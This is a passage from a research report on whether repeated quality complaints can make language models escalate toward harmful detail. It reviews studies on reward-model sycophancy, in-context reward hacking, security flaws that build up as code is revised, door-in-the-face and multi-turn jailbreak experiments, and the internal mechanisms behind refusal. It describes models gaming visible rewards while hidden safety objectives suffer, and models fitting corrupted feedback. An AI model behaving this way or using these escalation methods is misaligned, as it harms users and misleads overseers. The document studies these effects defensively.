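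Reward models also favour agreement with the user. The researchers took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then scored the wrong answer higher between 24% and 63% of the time. A reward model that favours agreement with a user who is wrong about a fact might also favour agreement with one who is wrong about how much detail an article needs. Trivia questions are very different from a request about car theft, but the trade-off explanation needs a score that changes in some such way because the user has expressed a view. The simple correction worked for the length bias but not for this one, because removing this bias also reduced agreement with users who were right.

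### An older result on information hazards

A reward model might also be lenient about certain kinds of harm. Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *Risk and Response in Large Language Models*, studied this using 38,961 conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to make Anthropic's early models misbehave. Anthropic had published a harmlessness score for each conversation from the reward model it used at the time. The researchers sorted the conversations by topic, assigned the topics to risk categories and compared average scores for successful attacks. On average, the reward model scored attacks involving information hazards as less harmful than those involving malicious uses or hateful content.

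This pattern calls for caution, partly because only 1,713 of the conversations were information hazards, compared with 12,397 malicious uses. Harandizadeh and colleagues confirmed the pattern with a second model that predicted harmlessness scores for new prompts, but they had trained it on the same scores, so its predictions would reflect whatever caused the pattern in them. They also found that chatbots mostly responded to information-hazard prompts by saying they didn't know (GPT-4 did so on 77% of them), and interpreted this as a less strict response. But many of these prompts asked for private information that the chatbots may not have had.

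The bigger problem for this report is that the study and OpenAI define information hazards differently. The study uses the term mainly for leaks of private or safety-critical information, while OpenAI's rule covers instructions for harmful activities. Harandizadeh and colleagues put conversations about making drugs under malicious uses, and they would probably have put a how-to article on stealing cars there too. So the study does not show that reward models scored operational detail leniently, although its terminology makes it easy to think so.

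It is an open question whether current reward models still score privacy leaks more leniently. In the closest newer result, Tanwar and Atanasova found that mixed training weakened some kinds of refusal more than others, but they used different categories.

### What users' reactions would teach

Some developers also train on how users react. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta with the heart emoji that users can attach to its chatbot's messages. About one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these "Love Reactions" from the response and up to ten turns of earlier conversation, and used it alongside separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

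The Love reward model sometimes gave lower scores to valid refusals, because users rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Using a safety classifier to filter these cases out of the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues left them in and relied on the safety reward to compensate.

Three versions of the assistant differed only in the weight on Love during training, with helpfulness fixed at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

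| Weight on Love | Change in Love Reactions | Responses containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Users often send a heart at the end of a conversation, so the assistant learned to end conversations, which explains the "bye" column. With the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye over and over to a user who had not finished. Helpfulness scores fell by about 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. Safety scores also fell, by a similar amount at both weights, so the safety reward limited the damage without preventing it. Response length hardly changed, but we can't draw general conclusions about length from this because the researchers had made sure that length had little effect on the Love reward model's scores.

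How Han and colleagues combined the rewards matters more here than the hearts do. Each reward model had its own set of prompts: the safety reward model scored responses to adversarial prompts, and the Love reward model scored responses to prompts from ordinary use. A complaint that an encyclopedia article is too short looks like ordinary use. In a system built this way, that conversation would most likely end up in the Love model's set, where nothing checks the new version of the article for harm, however large the weight on safety. Han and colleagues did not test this, and their safety reward could still have taught the language model habits that carry over to ordinary prompts.

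Hearts are a poor guide to how users feel about a draft article because they cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used the user's next message instead, which would capture a complaint directly. They labelled 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, an earlier Meta chatbot for social conversation, as good or bad by what the user did next, and trained a classifier to predict the label. The chatbot then wrote 20 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one the classifier scored highest.

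The table shows how often GPT-3.5 judged the resulting replies controversial or unfriendly. We added the second column, which gives the label that version 1 would get if the user replied, "This article is far too vague."

| What counts as a good reply | Label for version 1 | Controversial | Unfriendly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No signal (baseline) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user answers at all | Good | 24.5% | 12.5% |
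| The user writes at least 20 words | Bad | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least 5 words, with positive sentiment | Bad | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| The user writes at least 5 words, with joy | Bad | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Pang and colleagues found that rewarding a chatbot for any user reply made it more provocative, perhaps because annoyed people write back, while rewarding it for happy replies made it nicer. They reasonably conclude that the choice of signal affects behaviour, and on their measures the signals based on positive reactions look like the safe choice.

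Training on conversations with happy users could be dangerous when the request is for a borderline article. Users notice and dislike unfriendliness, so a happy user is some evidence that the assistant was friendly, but a user may be pleased with harmful operational detail. If the safe draft gets a complaint and the harmful one gets a delighted thank-you, a signal based on sentiment labels the safe draft bad and the harmful one good. An assistant trained on enough of these conversations would learn to write the harmful version first.

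## Experiments on repeated revision

A score can also shape a model's answers within a single conversation, without further training, because the model sees each round of feedback when it writes the next version. Madaan and colleagues, who built the revision loop described earlier, warned that bad actors could use prompting to steer a model towards toxic or harmful text, and that their method did not explicitly guard against this. Later experiments suggest that harm can also occur without anyone intending it, because a model that revises its work to improve one measure of quality can make unmeasured qualities worse.

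The experiments involve tweets, college essays and computer code. None of them measures operational detail, so the evidence is indirect. It shows how revision affects properties that the feedback doesn't address, but not whether a model will release information it was trained to withhold.

### Tweets that attract more attention

*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes a model whose job is to increase engagement on Twitter. The model retrieves its earlier tweets into its context and rewrites them to be more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity. Ordinary reward hacking happens during training, when a model learns to score well in a way its developers did not want. In the *in-context* version, the model's parameters never change, and the harmful side effect comes only from the text that accumulates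 in its context.

The audience in this experiment was simulated, according to Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, which describes toxicity as a secondary objective that degraded while the model optimised for engagement. (The lead authors share a surname. Alexander Pan led the work on tweets and Jane Pan a study of essays.)

A hypothetical example shows how such a loop can raise toxicity when nobody has asked for it. Suppose that in each round the model writes two variations on the current tweet and keeps the more engaging one. The variations differ randomly in engagement and toxicity, which have correlation ρ. The better of two random draws is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, so each round adds an average of 0.56 standard deviations to engagement and 0.56ρ to toxicity. If ρ is 0.3, ten rounds add 5.6 standard deviations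 of engagement and 1.7 of toxicity. If ρ is zero, toxicity stays the same on average.

For the car-theft article, the damage from repeated complaints should depend on how strongly the amount of operational detail in a longer version correlates with how satisfying it seems. If a section on insurance satisfies the user as well as a list of tools would, the correlation is low and the complaints should do little damage. Nobody appears to have measured this correlation.

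Alexander Pan and colleagues also conclude that testing with a fixed set of prompts cannot reveal an effect that appears only when a model's output returns to it as input. A developer who tests an assistant only on opening requests would also miss escalation caused by quality critiques, because the first version would pass.

The tweet study dates from 2024, and developers have since replaced the models it tested several times. Two papers from 2026 tested related behaviour in newer models. In one of them, *COBALT*, models wrote code and received feedback from test cases that the experimenters had deliberately corrupted. The models could change only their code, not the tests, and even the latest models often changed their code to fit the incorrect feedback. A user who says that an encyclopedia article needs more operational detail is also giving incorrect feedback, if the standard is a real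 encyclopedia.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that frontier models, without any training on the task, scored well on the reward they could see and worse on hidden safety objectives. This suggests that recent models still have the underlying tendency, but the experiment had no revision loop, so it is not evidence that repeated feedback makes the tendency stronger.

### Essays that score higher and read no better

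Jane Pan and colleagues studied a loop much closer to the one in the car-theft example, because its feedback was about writing. They took 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of a model acted as judge, giving each essay written criticism and scores out of 10. Another copy acted as author and rewrote the essay in response. Both had the same rubric, which covered grammar, depth, vividness of detail and style. The loop ran for five rounds, with either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in both roles.

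The researchers then hired 23 annotators with a background in the humanities to score the essays using the same rubric. Three annotators graded each essay, and none of them saw two versions of the same essay.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the annotators', and in the last round the annotators' scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Grammar was the only criterion on which both sets of scores kept rising. On the others, the annotators' scores stopped rising after one round or even fell.

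A second GPT-3.5 judge scored each version without seeing the earlier drafts and reviews, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The same model judged reasonably well outside the revision loop, so the inflated scores came from the judge's place in it. The gap was clearest when judge and author saw the same amount of history. When one saw three previous rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant, even though one of them had more context than either had in the shortest matched setting.

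The researchers suggest that both copies misread the rubric in the same way because they share a history. An assistant that checks its drafts for harm at the end of the conversation that produced them might have a similar problem. Version 3 of the car-theft article could look like a set of instructions to a checker that has not read version 2, but like a modest extension to one that just has. The essay study measured quality, not harm, so this is only a guess.

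In one of the published examples, the judge described the details of a student's essay as somewhat vague and lacking in vivid description. Over two rounds, GPT-3.5, acting as the author, strengthened the adjectives and adverbs and added two general sentences about leadership, but no new events. The judge's score for detail rose from 5 to 9. In the next round, after a review with no suggestions, GPT-3.5 returned the same text, and the judge gave it 7 for detail.

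So a model can satisfy a complaint about vagueness with decoration instead of specifics. This is encouraging for the car-theft article, but GPT-3.5 had little else to add, because its only information about the student's life came from the essay. An assistant writing about car theft may have many specifics to add.

GPT-4 showed a smaller gap. Its scores were inflated in the middle rounds, but the annotators' scores were rising by the end. This is some evidence that the problem is smaller in more capable models, but two models are too few to assume the trend holds for current ones.

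### Code that improves and becomes less secure

Code is easier to grade than essays because reviewers can count its security flaws. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten C and Java programs that had passed expert review and several static analysis tools, which scan code for known kinds of flaw. They asked GPT-4o to improve each program over ten rounds, giving it the previous result and the same kind of request each time. They repeated this with four kinds of request, which produced 40 chains and 400 versions. The researchers used the tools and manual review to find 387 distinct flaws in these versions.

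Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* with GPT-4o on 24 programs in Python and Java. They used one scanner and counted the chains that ended with more flaws than they started with.

| What the user asked for | Distinct flaws (Shukla and colleagues) | Of which critical | Chains that ended worse (Chen and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New features | 158 | 29 | 52.8% |
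| Faster or leaner code | 124 | 37 | 38.2% |
| Better code, with nothing specified | 67 | 14 | 44.5% |
| More secure code | 38 | 7 | 28.6% |

Across all four kinds of request, 43.7% of Chen and colleagues' chains ended worse. Each kind had the same number of chains, so this figure should equal the average of the four rates in the table, but that average is 41%. The percentages are therefore best read as approximate.

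The prompts in the third row, including "Make this code better", are the closest to quality feedback. In one of these chains, a database program began with a standard protection that stops a user's input from running as a command. By the second round, GPT-4o had removed the protection while simplifying the code. Requests for new features are less similar to quality feedback because they specify what to add.

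In these experiments, as in quality-critique escalation, the user asks for nothing harmful, the model decides what to change, and each version looks like an improvement. Shukla and colleagues note that the code generally appeared more sophisticated with every round, which could lead developers to trust it. A user who gets a longer and more authoritative article on car theft could make the same mistake.

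But a security flaw is usually an error that endangers the person who uses the program, while operational detail endangers other people and is most dangerous when it is correct. Refusal training also has little to do with security flaws, since no developer trains a model to decline when a user wants faster code. More capable models should leave fewer flaws in the programs they write, but they could also reveal more about crimes such as stealing cars.

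#### Why the flaws accumulate

The programs started with no known flaws, so at first the count could only go up. Shukla and colleagues report that critical flaws rose by 37.6% after five rounds, but a percentage increase can't be calculated from zero, and their tables don't show which round they compared with. The average number of flaws per version is more informative. It was 2.1 in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7 and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10.

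If GPT-4o wrote each version from scratch with the same chance of failure, the average should stay level. A steady chance of failure could produce that rise if GPT-4o kept most of the flaws it had already introduced. The 387 distinct flaws come to 9.7 per chain, and a late version contained 6.2, so roughly two-thirds of the flaws that ever appeared in a chain were still there near the end, assuming both figures count flaws in the same way. Chance failures that GPT-4o carried into later drafts would explain this pattern well.

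Requests for features led to four times as many flaws as requests for security, even though every chain had the same number of rounds and a draft in view. This fits the trade-off explanation, in which the model gives up some of one quality to supply more of another. Even when asked directly for security, GPT-4o introduced new flaws, and only 27% of those rounds made the program more secure overall.

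Adding features also adds code, which creates more places for flaws. Shukla and colleagues found that a 10% increase in a program's complexity was associated with 14.3% more flaws. Chen and colleagues found almost no relationship between the number of lines changed and whether a chain got worse, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.16 across the kinds of request. Neither study included a neutral rewrite, so we can't tell how many flaws GPT-4o would have introduced if the user had only asked for the same program again.

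#### Newer models

Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-5-Nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, with 96 chains for each model. This time they counted only critical and high-severity flaws, so the results can't be compared directly with the 43.7% for GPT-4o.

| Model | Chains that ended with more serious flaws | Average change per program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-Nano | 10.5% | +0.13 |
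| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2% | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.2% | −0.13 |

The paper emphasises the middle column, but the results in the last column are less alarming. Some chains got worse and others got better, and the average number of serious flaws barely changed. This looks more like random variation between versions than a steady decline.

The scanner missed some security problems. When a user asked for simpler code, for example, a model deleted a function that validated input, and the scanner reported no new flaw because the remaining code matched none of its patterns. Chen and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 review the code as well. It found that 12.5% of GPT-5-Nano's chains ended with more of these less visible problems. Adding security guidance to the prompts reduced the figure only to 10.4%.

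Chen and colleagues also tried rejecting every revision in which the scanner found a new flaw. No chain ended worse by the scanner's count, but the share with more of the less visible problems rose from 12.5% to 20.8%. They suggest that the model may take a clean scan as proof of safety and attempt bigger changes. That is possible, but the share was back at 12.5% when they combined the same scan with functional tests, so the increase could be noise. They were also testing these methods as rivals to their own defence. The safer conclusion is that checking for one kind of harm did not reduce the others.

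### What current models do with criticism

*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model's next attempt changes in response to criticism. The study covered 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, with tasks in coding, medicine, research and following complex instructions.

They measured success in two ways. *Pass@K* is the chance that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds when the model makes each attempt from the original prompt alone. *Seq@K* is the chance of success within *K* attempts when the model sees its earlier attempts and gets feedback after every failure. Pass@K therefore shows how much success repeated chances alone can explain, and the difference between the two measures shows what feedback and earlier attempts add.

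Feedback often helped much more than independent retries. On a set of hard medical conversations, GPT-5.2 succeeded on 7.5% of tasks within five independent attempts and on 80% within five attempts with feedback. On tasks that required specialist knowledge, Opus 4.7 went from 7% to 50%. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of feedback, because Yen and colleagues used whichever kind of detailed feedback worked best for each model on those same tasks. The gains from independent retries had almost no correlation with the gains from feedback (−0.08 across 26 pairs of model and benchmark), so a model that benefits from one won't necessarily benefit from the other.

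The feedback in these comparisons usually specified what was missing, which "too short" does not. Yen and colleagues tested less informative feedback on the specialist tasks. They counted how many of the requirements missed in the first attempt were met in the best later attempt. The figures combine results from five models, with 30 tasks each.

| What the model saw before trying again | Missed requirements later met |
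| --- | --- |
| Nothing (independent attempts) | 36.5% |
| Its earlier attempts and the fact that they had failed | 34.4% |
| A critique by a model that did not know the grading criteria | 36.8% |
| A critique by a model that knew them | 73.8% |

Revising after a bare failure message or an uninformed critique worked no better than starting over. If complaints about an encyclopedia article worked the same way, saying "not good enough" three times would be about as risky as asking for the article in four separate conversations.

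But some complaints carry more information than that. "Too vague" indicates that the answer should be more specific, even if it doesn't indicate which details to add. Some models can also work out what is wrong for themselves. In coding, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 17 to 26 percentage points over independent attempts after learning only that its code had failed, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash changed by at most 3.3 points. The better a model is at inferring what a dissatisfied user wants, the less its revisions will resemble independent attempts.

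#### Revisions that ignore the feedback or break something else

Models don't always act on criticism. Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 label 842 revisions by how much of the feedback they satisfied, and it labelled 22% as satisfying none of it, 34% some and 44% all. A second Claude model agreed on the category for 80% of the revisions it checked, but no human labelled them. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted identical code in 48% of its revisions, while Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did.

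Madaan and colleagues read 35 cases in which models from 2023 had failed to improve code or a maths solution by revising it. The feedback proposed an unsuitable fix in 61% of the cases and put the error in the wrong place in another 33%. The model received good feedback but carried it out badly in only 6%. Most of the failures therefore came from bad feedback, which is more worrying than poor execution if the feedback is to make an article more operational.

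Two runs from Yen and colleagues are suggestive, although the researchers chose them as illustrations. In one, GPT-5.2 had instructions to advise on side jobs and decline anything else. It answered an off-topic question about painting and received feedback that it should have declined. It still answered the question in all five attempts, changing only which side job it recommended. Gemini 3 Flash received the same kind of feedback and passed on its fourth attempt. The consistency explanation predicts that a model that has already answered will keep answering, as GPT-5.2 did despite explicit criticism.

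In the other run, GPT-5.2 reviewed a podcast under 18 requirements. One was not to fix content that raised serious ethical concerns. The first attempt failed four requirements, including this one. The third and fourth attempts met it, but the fifth, which fixed the last remaining fault, broke it again by proposing rewrites where the grader expected the model to escalate. Yen and colleagues also found that many revisions satisfied all the feedback but still failed because they broke something that had been right before. This was most common in tasks with many requirements and less common in coding.

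### How the explanations fare

These experiments support the trade-off and consistency explanations most, and the two seem to work together. What the user asks for influences which quality suffers, and much of the damage then remains in later drafts. The repeated-chances explanation can account for much of what happens after an uninformative complaint and for the small average changes in newer models' code, but not for the large gains from specific feedback or the rising average in GPT-4o's programs.

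If earlier drafts make later ones more harmful, an obvious remedy is to remove them from the context. Yen and colleagues tested something similar by replacing a model's earlier attempts with a summary. Success rates hardly changed in coding and instruction-following, but they fell by 6.1 percentage points on specialist tasks, 7.2 on research tasks and 14.4 on medical tasks. Writing an encyclopedia article is more like the tasks where success rates fell, so a user who wanted an honest revision would probably get a worse one. Yen and colleagues did not measure harm, and a summary might preserve the level of detail that the developer wanted to remove.

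The wording explanation remains untested because it concerns requests that a model would refuse if the user made them openly, and a model has no reason to refuse to improve a college essay or speed up a program.

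## Experiments on refusal across several turns

To test the wording explanation, an experimenter must take requests that a model sometimes refuses and vary what comes before them. The most careful experiment of this kind is in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. No user in it complains about quality, so its evidence on quality-critique escalation is indirect. The experiment also bears on the consistency explanation, because the earlier turns include the model's own replies.

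### Asking for less after a refusal

The title refers to a persuasion technique in which someone asks for a lot, gets turned down, and then asks for the smaller thing they wanted all along. In the original 1975 field experiment on people, 50% of those who had first refused a larger request agreed to the smaller one, compared with 16.7% of those who heard only the smaller one.

In the experiment on models, every conversation ended with one of 60 questions asking for a negative opinion about an institution, such as which advertising agency is the most complacent about its known problems. Nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received each question ten times in each of four conditions.

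In the first condition, the user asked only the question. In the second, the model first answered a harmless factual question on the same topic. In the third, the user first made a larger version of the request, asking the model to rank every institution of that kind, call the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. In the fourth, the user first made a larger request based on a different question. The models declined most of these larger requests, at least in part. Two judge models from other companies read the final question and reply, and a reply counted as compliance only if both classified it that way.

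The last three columns show the change in percentage points from asking directly. The figures for unrelated refusals come from a separate run with its own baseline.

| Model | Compliance when asked directly | After answering a harmless question | After an unrelated refusal | After a larger version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | −18.5 | +16.8 | +36.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | −3.7 | +0.3 | +13.7 |
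| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | −6.2 | +10.7 | +25.8 |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | −15.6 | −6.5 | +16.7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | −29.5 | −30.5 | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | −17.8 | −23.8 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | −34.5 | −12.8 | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | −24.0 | −25.8 | −23.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | −10.5 | −11.8 | −2.2 |

The technique raised compliance in four of the five Anthropic models and lowered it in Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could be chance. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied at similar rates when asked directly, but the same earlier turn raised Opus 5's rate and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The technique did not consistently raise or lower compliance in newer or larger models either. An experiment on quality feedback that used only one company's models could therefore produce a result that does not hold for another's.

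All nine models complied more after refusing a larger version of the same request than after refusing an unrelated request, by 0.7 to 22.8 points. Asking for less therefore seems to increase compliance in all of them, and the models differ in how they react to having just refused.

These results cover a narrow kind of request. All 60 questions follow one template, models wrote most of the wording, and the experimenters kept only questions that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four tries. Companies can also change eight of the nine models without notice, so the figures describe the models as they were in August 2026.

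### Requests for something usable

An opinion about an advertising agency contains no operational detail, so the experimenters repeated the test with requests from public benchmarks. For each model, they chose requests that it refused on some tries and answered on others. No model became significantly more compliant after refusing a larger version. Opus 5, whose compliance had risen the most on the opinion questions, complied 13.3 percentage points less often, but with only 30 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −33.3 to +6.7.

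The experimenters attribute the difference to what the requests ask for, since most of the refused benchmark requests were for something operational. They tested this in the rewriting experiment mentioned earlier, where the new versions asked for an explanation of the same topic. They sent each new version four times to the model that had sometimes refused the original. In 263 of the 265 cases, the model never refused. In one of the other two, it refused once, and in the other, the company's separate filter blocked the request.

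The rewriting changed both the wording and what was requested. The experimenters have not run a control that rephrases each request while still asking for instructions. They also left out the openly harmful benchmarks. But an effect this large is hard to explain by a lucky choice of words.

In the car-theft example, this rewriting would turn a request for version 4 into a request for version 1. Quality-critique escalation goes in the opposite direction, and the user never changes the request. If refusal depends on what the model is about to write, refusals should start somewhere around version 3. If it depends on the kind of text the user has named, the complaints should not trigger a refusal, because an encyclopedia article is still an explanation after three of them. The rewriting experiment can't separate these possibilities, because rewriting a single request changes both the kind of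 text named and the expected answer.

The benchmark test also weakens the case against the repeated-chances explanation, in which each turn is simply another chance to fail. Compliance had dropped after a harmless question, which counted against the turns being independent, but on the benchmark requests the effect was around zero or slightly positive. For requests that could lead to operational detail, this experiment therefore gives little reason to reject the explanation.

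### What an earlier reply commits a model to

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* suggests that a model tends to stay consistent with the position it took in its previous turn. When a model declined to give a negative opinion, its usual reason was that any answer would be a guess. That reason does not rule out a single pick clearly labelled as opinion, so the model can give one without contradicting itself. But if a model has refused to give instructions, giving a smaller set would still contradict that refusal.

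The experimenters had preregistered a more specific prediction, that Opus 5 would change its answer when it had refused because it would have had to guess, but not when it had refused because the request was wrong in itself. They couldn't test this because independent coders put none of the 60 refusals clearly in the second group. The consistency account is therefore an interpretation of the results, and it doesn't explain why Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5 reacted so differently to an unrelated refusal.

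If the account is right, a model that has already answered once is less likely to refuse later. In quality-critique escalation, the model answers an acceptable first request, so when the user complains, the context contains a draft but no refusal for the model to stay consistent with.

However, the drop in compliance after a harmless question shows that an earlier answer doesn't make a model answer everything that follows. Perhaps it only makes the model more likely to comply with similar requests. Writing a longer draft of an article is much like writing the first draft, whereas criticising an advertising agency has little in common with listing the services that agencies offer.

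The paper cites an experiment closer to this situation, in which Meincke and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini a scripted record of earlier compliance in the conversation. The share of objectionable requests it did not refuse rose from 32.7% to 65.8%. In another experiment, having the same model first refuse a larger request made no clear difference. The two experiments used different requests, so the effects aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that earlier compliance can influence a model's later responses more than an earlier refusal does. In both, the user then made a new request, which a user who only gives feedback on quality never does.

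Opus 5 did not always refuse the larger request outright, and sometimes gave part or all of the ranking. It complied with the smaller request 42.3% of the time after a clean refusal and at least 97% of the time otherwise. This difference does not show escalation, which requires a model to go further than its previous answer, because naming the worst institution revealed nothing new when Opus 5 had already ranked them. Opus 5 probably also gave rankings on the topics where it was most willing to give opinions anyway.

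An early refusal can also make later refusals more likely. The paper cites Singhania and colleagues (2025), who found that attack success fell from 54.7% to 6.6% in conversations where the model's first response was a refusal. Some of that difference must come from the requests themselves, since models are more likely to refuse the worst ones at the start. Zeming Wei and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by placing examples of refusals in the context, which also reduced attack success. Using this as a remedy for quality-critique escalation would be unwise, because the developer would have to make the assistant refuse a legitimate request for an overview.

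None of these experiments tested quality feedback. In the door-in-the-face conversations, the user asked for less and specified what they wanted, while a user who calls an article "too vague" asks for more and leaves the model to decide what to add. The same design could test quality feedback if the first turn were an acceptable request that the model answers and the last turn were only a complaint.

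### Whether longer conversations cause more failures

Researchers have published several kinds of attack that escalate gradually, and these succeed against many models. Knowing how much of that success comes from the length of the conversation would help in understanding the effect of quality feedback. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared single messages with longer conversations using the *attack success rate*, the share of test conversations in which a judge finds that the model produced harmful output.

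One benchmark contains 10,389 sets of scripted user messages, each two to six turns long, based on 2,665 harmful aims. These conversations succeeded more often than single messages generated for the same aims, and the gap grew with the number of turns. The gap was widest in the categories of harm where single messages had worked least well. In the five lowest-scoring categories, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8%. A developer who tests only single messages could therefore put the least effort into the kinds of harm that longer conversations make much more likely.

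But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conversation length. Song and colleagues built the multi-turn benchmark from conversations that had already succeeded against a set of models, and they generated the single messages with a different tool. They also picked the five categories because their single-turn scores were the lowest. Some of those scores were probably low by chance, so any second measurement would tend to be higher.

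The measured success rate also depends on which model judges the replies. On replies from a small DeepSeek model, Llama Guard counted 83.3% of the benchmark's conversations as successful, while GPT-4o-mini counted 26.6%. When people checked a sample of the DeepSeek model's replies, they found that Llama Guard had flagged 60% of the harmless ones as harmful.

Llama Guard was much more reliable on replies from Llama 3.1 8B, where its labels matched human judgments 92.6% of the time, so those results give a better estimate of the effect of repeated chances. Running each conversation up to five times instead of once raised the success rate from 68.2% to 91.3%, without any extra turns. If every run had had the same independent chance of success, the rate would have reached 99.7%, so some conversations must be much less likely to succeed than others.

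Song and colleagues wrote the user messages in advance. The model sees its earlier answers, but the user never reacts to them, so the results can't show what happens when someone reads a draft and is unhappy with it.

### Frequent refusals and frequent failures

*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as mental health counsellors in conversations of up to ten turns with simulated clients. A judge model rated the harm in each conversation from 1 to 5, and a score of 2 or more counted as a failure. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest refusal rate, 85.9%, but failed in 97.0% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed just as often, with a refusal rate of 3.8%.

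Haiku's two rates are compatible because they measure different things. Over ten turns, a counsellor can decline one thing and still say something harmful. Many of the failures also involved nothing that a model would normally refuse. In one example, which scores 4 on the judge's scale, a client says that herbal supplements work as well as antidepressants, and the counsellor replies sympathetically without correcting the claim. A developer who counts refusals would miss this reply and version 4 of the car-theft article, which the model can produce without refusing anything.

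The paper attributes part of the failure rate to "iterative refinement", the evaluators' automated search for failures. When a conversation produced too little harm, a program used the judge's comments to change the simulated client's approach and the test continued, for up to five rounds of changes. This differs from a revision loop because the counsellor model was not revising an answer in response to criticism from the client.

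Without the search, Haiku's failure rate was 0.789 and its refusal rate was 0.832, so the search found many more failures while the refusal rate barely changed. Repeated attempts could explain the increase in failures. If each attempt independently had a 0.789 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in two attempts would be 0.955.

Lee and colleagues also removed the multi-turn conversation while keeping the rest of the method. The failure rate fell from 97.8% to 50.4% for GPT-3.5, from 91.6% to 14.5% for Llama 3.1 and from 98.0% to 16.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is a cleaner test of conversation length than the one in MultiBreak, but some of the harms, such as making a client dependent on the counsellor, develop over time almost by definition. Detail in an article doesn't need several turns to develop, since a model could write version 4 in its first reply.

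### Whether refusing and writing harmful text share a mechanism

The wording explanation holds only if a model can write operational detail without triggering a refusal. That would be difficult if the same internal mechanism controlled both refusing and writing the detail. Two studies from 2026 suggest that different mechanisms control them, although neither study involved quality feedback or several turns of conversation.

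Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, disabled selected parameters in three open models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, much as neurologists learn what a brain region does from patients who have lost it. First they estimated how much each parameter contributed to a set of harmful responses. For a parameter *w*, the score is

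*w* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *L* measures how improbable the model finds the harmful response. Setting *w* to zero changes *L* by roughly minus this amount, so a strongly negative score identifies a parameter that helps the model to write the response. The researchers spared any parameters that were also important for ordinary tasks and set the others to zero. They removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the total, or 40,000 to 80,000 parameters in the smallest model.

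The models then produced far less harmful text, even when the researchers had also disabled refusal. With refusal disabled, they often answered harmful requests incoherently. The scoring tool gives low marks to replies that comply but give no specifics, so the models lost something close to operational detail.

The models could still recognise harmful requests, explain the dangers and refuse. When the researchers disabled the parameters for refusal instead, the models could still write harmful text. The two sets of parameters barely overlapped. After further training on harmful examples, the models that had lost the ability to write harmful text largely regained it, so they had still contained the knowledge.

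Zhao and colleagues had already shown that recognising harm and refusing are separate, and writing harmful text now appears to be separate from both. Orgad and colleagues describe refusal as a gate, and argue that safety training adjusts the gate without modifying the abilities behind it. The separation isn't perfect, though. The altered models followed instructions less well and refused more harmless questions about financial advice.

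Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, studied refusal in the internal activity of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, of incomplete questions and of tasks the model cannot do. For each kind, they calculated the average difference in internal activity between prompts that call for a refusal and harmless ones, which gives a direction in that activity. Most pairs of directions had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

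Strengthening any of the directions had almost the same effect: the models refused more of everything. With the direction for incomplete questions, for example, one model refused 92% of the prompts it should refuse and 94% of the harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. When Joad and colleagues removed a direction calculated from all 11 kinds together, 70% to 87% of the refusals disappeared, depending on the model. They conclude that different refusals share a core that works like a single control.

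These findings make the wording explanation plausible. If a complaint about quality doesn't turn that control up, the model can write harmful detail even though it would label the detail harmful if asked.

But neither study shows which parts of a conversation turn the control up. Joad and colleagues measured it just before the reply, when earlier drafts could have affected it as much as the latest complaint. The consistency explanation fits equally well with a separate gate, because those drafts could be keeping the gate open.

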